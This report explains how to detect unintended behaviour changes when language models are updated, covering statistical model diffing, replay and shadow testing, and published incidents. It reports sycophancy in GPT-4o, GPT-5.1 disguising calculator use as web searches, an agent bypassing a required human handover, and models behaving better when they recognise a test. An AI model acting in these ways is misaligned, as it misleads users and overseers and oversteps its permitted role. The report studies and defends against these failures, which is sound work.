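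Testing 135 statements at the usual 5% level would let about seven pass by chance even if the models were identical. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the *M* *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank *i* for which

*p*<sub>(*i*)</sub> ≤ 0.05 × *i* / *M*.

It accepts every statement up to that rank. If only one of the 135 statements is accepted, its *p*-value must be below 0.0004, but if 41 are accepted, the largest *p*-value among them need only be below 0.015. The procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false statements among those accepted, to 5%. This is more lenient than limiting the chance of any error, which suits a search because the only harm from a false lead is an unnecessary follow-up test.

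Finally, GPT-5 summarises the accepted statements as a few themes. Nobody tests these themes, so they are a reading aid rather than a result.

Proposing, checking and summarising cost about 9 cents per statement. That comes to about 18 dollars per pair of models for the 200 groups in the three banks, not counting the computing needed to generate the answers.

### Thirty-six planted personas

To test whether the search can find a known change, Pope and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a copy instructed to answer like a person with a certain trait, such as an interest in acquiring power or a belief in Hinduism. They tested 36 traits, one at a time, and ran the search four times for each. For each trait, they counted only findings from the 35 groups of prompts about the other traits.

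In one example, the plain model and the copy with the Hindu persona were asked whether they would say that same-sex attraction is natural. The plain model cited current scientific understanding, while the copy discussed the Vedas. In its statement, GPT-5 wrote that the copy "answers through a Hindu-dharma lens".

On average, 34.6 of the 35 groups produced an accepted statement, with a mean AUC of 0.94. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether each statement named the planted trait. At least one statement named it in every run, and on average 65% of the groups produced such a statement.

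The perfect record is weaker evidence than the 65%. A judge that wrongly reported a match one time in ten would find at least one match among 35 statements in 97% of runs. On a sample of 60 statements, Gemini agreed with two human raters 83% and 77% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 77% of the time. Some matches are therefore doubtful, but such errors are unlikely to explain the 65% rate.

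The rate was 88% for a desire to influence the world but 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model rarely expressed even when instructed to. The test was also fairly easy, because the instruction applied to every answer and the prompts asked for opinions. A side effect of a real update may appear in far fewer answers.

### Three real modifications

Pope and colleagues then compared three open models with modified versions. The table gives the average number of accepted statements over three runs.

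| Modification | Persona, 135 groups | BOLD, 50 groups | TruthfulQA, 15 groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

Reasoning distillation trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. As expected, the new model analysed prompts step by step. It also described itself as an AI, rejected harmful requests and supported human oversight more often than the original model.

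Knowledge editing changed ten facts in Llama 3 8B by altering its weights directly. One edit made the model answer that Abel Seyler was living in Tirana, the capital of Albania, when he died. Scores on a standard test of how strongly the model agrees with the Persona statements moved by only 0.015 on average. But the search found that the edited model drifted into Albanian, Belarusian and Soviet politics on unrelated prompts, and described entertainers as exiles and political prisoners. This is the best argument for searching, since the standard test missed the fault and no tester would have written a case for it.

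Another comparison used a version of Llama 2 7B that had been trained to forget Harry Potter. On the Wikipedia openings, this model left blanks or gave vague and incorrect completions more often than the original. None of the accepted statements mentioned Harry Potter, so the search had found damage outside the topic the model was meant to forget. The differences were mild, and the highest AUC was 0.644.

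Pope and colleagues cite the zero for unlearning on Persona as evidence that the search doesn't invent differences. The result is encouraging, but the unlearned model does differ from the original, so nobody knows whether zero was the right answer. Comparing a model with itself would be a cleaner test, because every accepted statement would be a false alarm.

The number of findings also depends on which model checks them. With the usual checker, the search accepted an average of 3.3 statements per prompt bank for unlearning, compared with 0.3 and 0.7 for two other checkers. For knowledge editing, the averages were 29, 14 and 17. All three checkers ranked the modifications in the same order, so the search is better at ranking updates by how much they changed the model than at counting the changes exactly.

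### Simple reading against internal features

A search can also use features, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that often correspond to something recognisable, such as a table or an apology. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to break this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested whether searching with these features finds more than having a language model read the answers, in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*.

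Both methods began with answers to 1,000 real chatbot prompts. In the simple method, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences within each pair of answers. A program grouped similar differences, and Gemini summarised each group as one statement. The other method ran all the answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, to find features that were active more often for one model's answers. Neither method needs access to the internals of the models being compared, so the airline could use both.

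A judge then checked each statement against pairs of answers to 500 new prompts, without knowing which model the statement was supposed to describe. Frequency is the share of pairs in which the behaviour appeared, and accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the judge attributed it to the expected model.

The methods were about equally accurate overall, and the changes they found appeared about equally often. The simple method usually described behaviour in general terms, while the feature method tended to report details. For example, the simple method found that a new version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used more tables, while the feature method found that it used more of the pipe and hyphen characters that make up a table. Only the simple method found that a version of Qwen fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. These results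 give a customer little reason to prefer the more complicated feature method.

### Methods that need access to the model

*BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares how well two models predict existing text. Both models process about 80 million words from websites, books, code and other sources. For each word, the program records a numerical description of its context and the probability each model gave it. A sparse autoencoder then finds groups of words in similar contexts that one model predicts consistently better, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet labels the groups.

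The chat version of Llama 2 7B predicted the text worse on average than the version without chat training. But it did better in 17 of the 26 groups that distinguished the two, including conversational phrases.

A model that predicts a word well won't necessarily write it more often, so Tjuatja and Neubig had Llama 2 13B and another open model, OLMo 2 13B, write freely, and counted eight strings of characters in 500 texts from each. The frequencies of six strings differed significantly in the predicted direction. For instance, Llama wrote more tabs and web addresses, and OLMo wrote more commas. These differences are real but have little to do with whether an assistant refunds the right customer.

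MNEME examines the models' internals. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a model and its modified version on about 200 million tokens of general text. A network called a crosscoder learned one set of around 100,000 features shared by both models. The researchers compared how much each feature contributed to each model's activity to see whether training had strengthened or weakened that feature. A language model then described the features and gave them topic labels. The method requires the weights of both models but not the training data.

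After three models had unlearned knowledge about weapons, MNEME predicted with 92% to 98% accuracy which benchmark subjects they had become worse at, compared with 47% for random choice. The results for harmful behaviour are harder to interpret. For a model fine-tuned on insecure code, MNEME found 68.2% of the side effects, its accuracy was also 68.2%, and every effect it flagged was real. These figures are consistent only if the test contained no harmless cases, so it could not detect false alarms, and a method that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

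In another test, the researchers fine-tuned a model on ordinary instructions, which can weaken its refusals. MNEME scored 92.9%, while GPT-4o scored 94.1% by guessing the likely effects from the kind of training. The paper's introduction gives lower figures for both tests: 50% for insecure code and 85% for ordinary instructions.

In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) train a small set of added weights so that a fine-tuned model outputs a description of how its own safety behaviour has shifted. They trained on data from 213 models, and the method also worked to some extent on models and safety categories outside that data. It could help a developer decide where to test first, but a customer without access to the model's weights can't use it.

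### Recognisable differences and important ones

A statement passes the statistical check if it helps tell two models apart, and differences in tone or layout are often enough. If a new model started every reply with "Certainly!", a statement about that opening would have an AUC near 1, although few customers would care. In the Gemini comparison by Kempf and colleagues, most differences were in formatting. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%.

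Sorting findings by strength can bury the important ones. The table shows two findings of the simple method for the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. Kempf and colleagues note that an earlier way of scoring such findings amounts to

frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1),

which gives the last column.

| Finding about the fine-tuned model | Frequency | Accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
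| Much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.73 |
| Unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 0.03 |

The harmful advice ranks far below the shorter answers because it appeared in only 17 of 500 pairs.

Automatic ratings of importance don't solve this. Three language models rated how interesting each finding was on a scale from 1 to 5, and the harmful advice averaged only 2.67. The feature method's version, which described potentially harmful advice presented as an overly confident solution, received 4.33, so the rating depended heavily on the wording. Someone who knows the product has to judge what a difference would mean for its users.

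An accepted statement can also combine several claims. Pope and colleagues point out that combining claims makes a statement better at distinguishing the models, and that a statement can pass the check without every claim being accurate. A harmless claim may be the only one that distinguishes the models, while the worrying claim next to it is wrong.

### From a finding to a regression test

Suppose the airline runs both models on 3,000 recent requests that are not in its test suite. Pope, Kempf, Tjuatja, Kassem and their colleagues all searched text, not tool calls, so the airline writes out each model's tool calls as text alongside its reply. It standardises dates and argument order so that the search doesn't report those as findings. How well a search works on such logs is an open question.

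One accepted statement, with an AUC of 0.74, is "The candidate is warmer and more reassuring, and more often offers to solve the problem itself." Staff split it into two claims. They only note the warmer tone, because it breaks no rule. The second claim could mean that the assistant hands fewer conversations to a person.

That is often welcome, but not always. Staff find requests in the logs from passengers who need a wheelchair or bottled oxygen on board. Airline policy requires a person to handle these requests, but the candidate changed the booking itself in several cases. Staff turn their suspicion into a rule with a clear right answer: if a customer mentions a medical or mobility need, the assistant must hand over the conversation to a person before changing anything.

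The test needs new requests because staff noticed the problem in the old ones and may have picked out an unlucky cluster. The search checked its whole statement on held-out answers, but not the narrower rule that staff wrote afterwards. Staff collect 400 new requests of this kind and set a tolerance of 5 percentage points before running either model.

| | Candidate hands over | Candidate doesn't | Total |
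|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Incumbent hands over** | 322 | 50 | 372 |
| **Incumbent doesn't** | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| **Total** | 332 | 68 | 400 |

The success rate falls from 93% to 83%. The standard error of this 10-point drop is 1.9 points, so the one-sided 95% bounds are 6.9 and 13.1 points. The candidate fails because even the lower bound exceeds the tolerance. The airline can now tell its engineers what to fix, and after the fix it needs another set of new requests for the final test.

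The rule then becomes a slice of the frozen suite for later updates. Only some findings should become slices, because each extra slice makes it harder for a good candidate to pass.

### When a search finds nothing

If a search finds nothing, the checking model couldn't reliably distinguish the two models on those prompts using any of the proposed statements. This makes a large, widespread change in those kinds of answers less likely, but it doesn't show that the update preserved any particular behaviour.

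A search can miss a change if its prompts don't bring it out. Kempf and colleagues also tested a version of Gemma fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. The model made this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but neither method found the trait. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal it, and even on those, both the original and the trained model assumed a female user in fewer than 7% of answers. Similarly, a search of the unlearned Llama model with Persona alone would have found nothing, while BOLD revealed the damage.

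A change can also be too rare. Suppose the candidate behaves differently in 5% of its answers and the checker recognises every one of them. The other 95% look alike, so the AUC is only 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.525. To detect an AUC above 0.5 with 80% power at the 5% level, the number of scored answers must be about

6.2 / (3 × (AUC − 0.5)<sup>2</sup>),

according to the planning formula of Pope and colleagues, which assumes that few scores are tied. That gives about 3,300 answers for this one statement, before any allowance for testing many statements. Pope and colleagues used at most 400. A wrong refund in one conversation out of 20 could easily escape such a search, although it would be a serious fault for the airline.

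The airline can measure how much its search misses by planting a fault. It adds an instruction to a copy of the incumbent, such as to issue refunds without searching the policy when a customer mentions a delay, and runs the search on the copy and the original. If the search misses the planted fault, finding nothing wrong with the candidate is weak evidence that it has no unintended changes. The airline can measure false alarms by using the search to compare the incumbent with itself.

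## What reports from deployed products show about missed regressions

If the airline's test suite and its search both miss a fault, the fault reaches customers, and the first sign of it may be a complaint. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several such failures in their products. The accounts concern real updates and many users, but the companies wrote them afterwards about their own mistakes and seldom give enough figures for others to check the conclusions.

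### GPT-4o and the tests that looked good

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version passed review.

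The update's reinforcement learning included a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. This signal and the update's other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

The offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results were generally good. None of the tests used for launch decisions measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version while the others keep the old one, then compares the two groups' ratings and usage. Users of the new version seemed to like it. The only doubts came from some of the expert testers who talk to each candidate before launch. They said the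 new version's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style.

OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. User ratings had helped to train the model and are also among the measures OpenAI uses in its A/B tests, so the favourable results were less independent than they looked. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well on such a test whether or not its answers are better. Similarly, an airline assistant that promised compensation the airline didn't owe would get excellent ratings until customers found that they hadn't received the money.

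The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt that Sunday and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch. It also said that testers' judgement could block a launch even when the A/B results were good.

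That last rule would have stopped this update, but it could also stop harmless ones, because a new model often feels different. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. A remark like "slightly off" is most useful as a reason to run a proper test. For example, testers could write new prompts in which the user is wrong or upset and compare the two models' responses.

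### Claude Code and changes around the model

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had gotten worse. Fortune (2026) reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool unusable for complex engineering. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

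| Change | In effect | Result | Why it got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent | Tests showed a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions, with a bug that kept deleting it | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices | The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for over an hour |
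| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | The first set of tests showed no loss |

None of these changes altered the models' weights, and Anthropic says its API was unaffected. Willison (2026), a software developer, also attributed the decline to the harness. An engineer who sent a frozen test suite directly to Opus 4.6 in February and again in April would have tested the same model under the same conditions and found no regression. The suite would have had to run through Claude Code, with its default settings, prompt and memory, to detect the decline.

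Anthropic's tests had detected the loss of quality from lower reasoning effort, so it wasn't really a missed regression. The company judged the loss small enough to accept, but many users disagreed. Users could switch back to high effort, but most stayed on the default, so the default determined the quality they got.

The caching bug is the one that affected tool selection. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history so the model can later refer to its reasons for each edit and tool call. To save users money, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The bug made the software delete it on every later turn too, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. The model continued the task with less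 and less information about why it had started it.

Anthropic attributes the odd tool choices to this loss of reasoning but does not report how many there were. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week. A test suite that starts a new conversation for every case could not trigger such a bug. The airline would need cases in which a customer asks about a refund, goes to lunch and then returns to the same chat.

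Anthropic later gave the faulty code change to two models for review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is weak evidence that automated review would prevent the next bug, because Anthropic already knew which change to examine and doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises on harmless changes.

The instruction to write less limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final response. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

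Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or the uncertainty. A team that checks several evaluations for a problem is more likely to find a drop by chance, although seeing the same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. A small suite can easily miss a drop of this size. If 9% of results differ between two versions, as in the airline's test, the standard error of a paired comparison is 3.0 points with 100 tasks and 1.3 points with 500.

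The instruction also took effect on the day Anthropic released Opus 4.7, so anyone who compared the new model with their experience of Opus 4.6 the week before was also comparing different system prompts. Anthropic has promised to run a broad suite of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to have more of its staff use the exact version that customers get.

### Neglected writing and spreading goblins

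At a developer town hall, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered a question about users who found GPT-5.2's writing more unwieldy and harder to read than GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," he said, as quoted by Futurism and in Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited capacity it sometimes neglects one thing while focusing on another.

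The remark confirms that the company saw a problem, but it includes no measurement and doesn't show whether any test had found the problem before launch. It also doesn't establish that training on code damaged the writing, because OpenAI may simply have done less of the work that had made GPT-4.5 write well. The writing may also have got worse before GPT-5.2, since GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 came between it and GPT-4.5. In that case, a regression test comparing GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 could have passed even though users who remembered GPT-4.5 were right to complain.

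Another case has better evidence about its cause. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces much of this to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward signal for that personality tended to score answers with these words higher than answers to the same problem without them.

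The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI thinks later training on the model's own outputs reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5, which began training before OpenAI had found the cause, had the same habit, although OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with that model.

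Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. They found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch. The mentions did little harm, but a reward for one personality had changed responses outside it, and the company's tests and usual measurements had missed this.

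### Reports that name tool choice

The clearest report from a developer about tool selection also concerns GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes "calculator hacking", in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. A forum user, Jayjader, quotes OpenAI as attributing this to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. If that is right, training intended to encourage searching taught the model to make calls that only looked like searches. Such calls would pass a test that checks only whether the model called the browser.

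The evidence is less clear for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Users complained about it around the launch of the model GPT-5-Codex in September 2025, and the following month a group of engineers spent a week looking for causes. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that they found several small faults rather than one large one. For example, when the model failed to edit a file with the patch tool, it sometimes deleted the file and created it again. The result is correct if both steps succeed, but an interruption between them leaves the user without the file. Tibo doesn't say whether earlier models did this less often, so it may be an old fault that people had only just noticed.

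In a September 2026 complaint, *Astra for Coding*, Armin reports that GPT-6 Astra often edits files with short Python scripts instead of the patch tool, far more than the earlier OpenAI models he had used. The edits may be correct, but a person can hardly follow them as they happen. Testing which tool the model selects would catch this change, which a check of the final files would miss.

Armin's evidence comes mainly from one 35-hour project in which agents worked unsupervised on the Python language itself, which he admits is an unusual case. He saw less of the behaviour in Pi, another coding tool, where the model mostly used the editing tool provided. The difference could depend on the coding tool as well as the model. To separate the two, someone would have to run the older model on the same tasks in both coding tools.

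### Replaying recorded requests

The airline can look for such changes before release by replaying conversations from its own logs and having the candidate model answer a customer's message in place of the old one. Unlike a fixed test suite, a sample of recent logs includes whatever customers have been asking lately.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes an OpenAI study of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. Another model graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers used the misbehaviour rates in the replayed responses to predict the rates after release, then checked the predictions against real traffic. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the predictions before looking at the real rates.

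The replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A test built from prompts that had caused trouble before was right in 7 of them. For 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the replay came closer to the real rate than the simple guess that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor, but its overall score was no better, partly because many of the rates had hardly changed.

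Williams and colleagues' largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 concerned tool use. They predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To look for the cause, they replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's real use, with GPT-5.4 itself generating the responses again. A faithful replay would produce the same rates as real use. The comparison pointed to differences between the replay system and the real one, which they say they have since addressed. The airline can use the same check to find out whether its simulated booking system changes how the incumbent model behaves.

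Replay is hardest when the candidate model chooses a different tool, because the log contains no result for that call. OpenAI has another language model simulate the result, using the original log, a copy of the code, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to some services. In a test on coding tasks, a model was given a real run and a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Without the extra help for the simulation, it chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time. But Williams and colleagues note that the original log helps less when the candidate takes a very different path, and tests of tool selection are meant to find such cases.

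Real conversations are useful for testing because they don't look like tests. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with almost all conventional tests. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test would score misleadingly well on a suite of tidy, invented requests.

Replay misses rare faults. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault that affects one conversation in ten million has about a 10% chance of appearing even once in a million replays. Recorded conversations also can't show how people will use a new feature, and they carry over the old model's habits, as the handover experiments showed. OpenAI's sample excluded API traffic, which would include the airline's assistant, so the airline has to replay its own requests.

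### Running the candidate unseen

The airline can instead send a copy of each live request to the candidate while the incumbent continues to serve the customer. The candidate's reply goes into a log, and the customer never sees it. Engineers often call this shadow testing. Unlike replaying old logs, it tests both models on current fares, cancellations and customers, and the requests pass through the real software. If the airline runs the complete new version of the assistant this way, including its memory and caching, the test will naturally include sessions that have been idle for an hour.

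The airline has to prevent the candidate from issuing real refunds, or customers would get two. Williams and colleagues point out more generally that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The airline can let the candidate look up bookings and search the policy, but it has to block or simulate any call that changes something. After a simulated change, the real booking no longer matches what the candidate has been told, so the later steps are less realistic.

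The customer's next message also responds to the incumbent. If the candidate asked for a booking reference and the incumbent didn't, the customer won't supply one. Running the candidate unseen therefore works well for comparing single decisions, but it can't show how a whole conversation with the candidate would end or whether customers would like its answers. The airline also still needs labels or a judge for the requests on which the models differ.

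### A/B tests and gradual release

Only a release to real customers shows how they react. In an A/B test, the airline assigns customers to the two versions at random and compares the groups over the same period. Using the same period matters because a model's behaviour also changes while it is in use. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single ChatGPT model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of that. If the airline compared this month's candidate with last month's incumbent, it could mistake such variation for an effect of the update.

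Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but it doesn't ensure that the test measures what matters. GPT-4o's A/B test showed that users liked the new version, and nothing in the account suggests that this result was wrong, but the test didn't measure whether the answers were good for them. The airline should therefore also measure outcomes that a pleasing tone can't easily change, such as how often staff later reverse refunds or how often customers write again about the same problem.

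An A/B test is also less precise than a paired test because each customer sees only one version. With a tolerance of 2 points, the airline needed about 2,780 requests per model for an unpaired comparison. If it sends 5% of its 50,000 monthly requests to the candidate, collecting enough for that model takes more than a month, and someone still has to label them.

In a gradual release, the airline raises the candidate's share of traffic in steps, perhaps from 1% to 10% and then to everyone, and stops if something goes wrong. This limits the damage but delays the discovery of rare faults. Suppose the candidate cancels the wrong booking once in 2,000 requests. A month at 1% of traffic covers 500 requests, with a 22% chance of at least one such error. A month at 10% raises the chance to 92%, and after full release there would be about 25 errors a month. The airline also has to notice an error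 before it can stop the release in response.

Anthropic has promised to gradually roll out any change that might reduce quality, with soak periods in which the change runs for some time before it reaches more users. The length of a soak period matters as much as the number of users, because some faults appear only in long conversations or when a customer comes back, and a customer promised a refund today may not complain until the end of the month.

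When several releases roll out gradually at the same time, it can be hard to tell which one caused a regression. The three changes to Claude Code affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The airline should record the model, prompt and software version behind every response, so that staff can compare customers who had a change with those who didn't.

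### How much a complaint proves

Complaints can reveal behaviour that nobody tested. Users noticed the decline in Claude Code before Anthropic's tests could reproduce it, and complaints about an overfamiliar model led OpenAI to discover its habit of mentioning goblins. But people also complain when nothing has changed. Suppose a coding agent fails on 10% of tasks and each of its 100,000 users gives it 20 tasks a week. The average user will see two failures a week, but by chance alone about 4,300 users will see five or more, and many of them will blame a new version if one has just come out.

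Changes in how people use a product can also worsen its results, even when the model stays the same. Tibo's team found that Codex users were connecting more outside tools over time, and that more sessions had become so long that the software replaced the earlier conversation with a summary. Performance fell as the number of summaries grew. A user who gave the agent longer tasks could therefore get worse results and wrongly conclude that the model had changed. In the Claude Code case, users were right that the product had become worse, although the models were unchanged.

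The number of complaints is a poor measure of how common a fault is. It rises with publicity and the number of users, and it misses faults that please people. For example, users had little reason to complain when GPT-4o praised their bad decisions.

A complaint is useful when it comes with a record that engineers can trace. OpenAI improved the feedback command in Codex so that engineers could trace a conversation to the hardware it had run on, and the team began sorting more than 100 reports a day. These changes helped the team link replies that switched language mid-sentence to a bug in how the software chose tokens. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, too few to be noticeable in an average.

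The airline can group its complaints by type of request and collect new requests of each type for both models. Rerunning only the candidate on the conversations that customers complained about would be misleading, because some of those conversations would succeed on a second attempt even if nothing had changed.

Even a thorough investigation can miss a fault. johnzfitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* describes a regression in the Codex command-line program that began with version 0.43 on 1 October 2025. Tibo's team had evaluated every version from 0.40 onwards, but its report at the end of October doesn't mention this fault. By his own account, johnzfitch reported the cause in January 2026, about three months after the regression began, with benchmarks and steps to reproduce it. The fault can't explain the earliest complaints, which began in September, and its effect on users' work is uncertain.

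### The regressions that nobody reports

A company usually publishes an account of a regression only after it has reached users and attracted attention. The public rarely hears about bad updates that tests stopped, and faults that nobody notices go unreported. Published accounts therefore can't show what share of harmful changes a company's tests miss. Three published failures could be the only harmful changes the company ever made, or they could be three out of 300, with the tests having caught the other 297.

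These reports also over-represent faults that users can easily notice. Thousands of programmers use Claude Code all day and discuss it in public, so a decline in its quality is soon reported. If an airline's model wrongly refuses a passenger a refund and politely explains the fare rules, the passenger may never learn that last month's model would have granted it.

To estimate how many regressions its tests miss, the airline can have staff check a random sample of conversations after each release. If they review 1,000 and find 12 in which the new model chose the wrong tool in a way the suite had never covered, the rate of such errors in the sample is 1.2%. Staff can then rerun both models on similar requests to find out which of those errors the update introduced.
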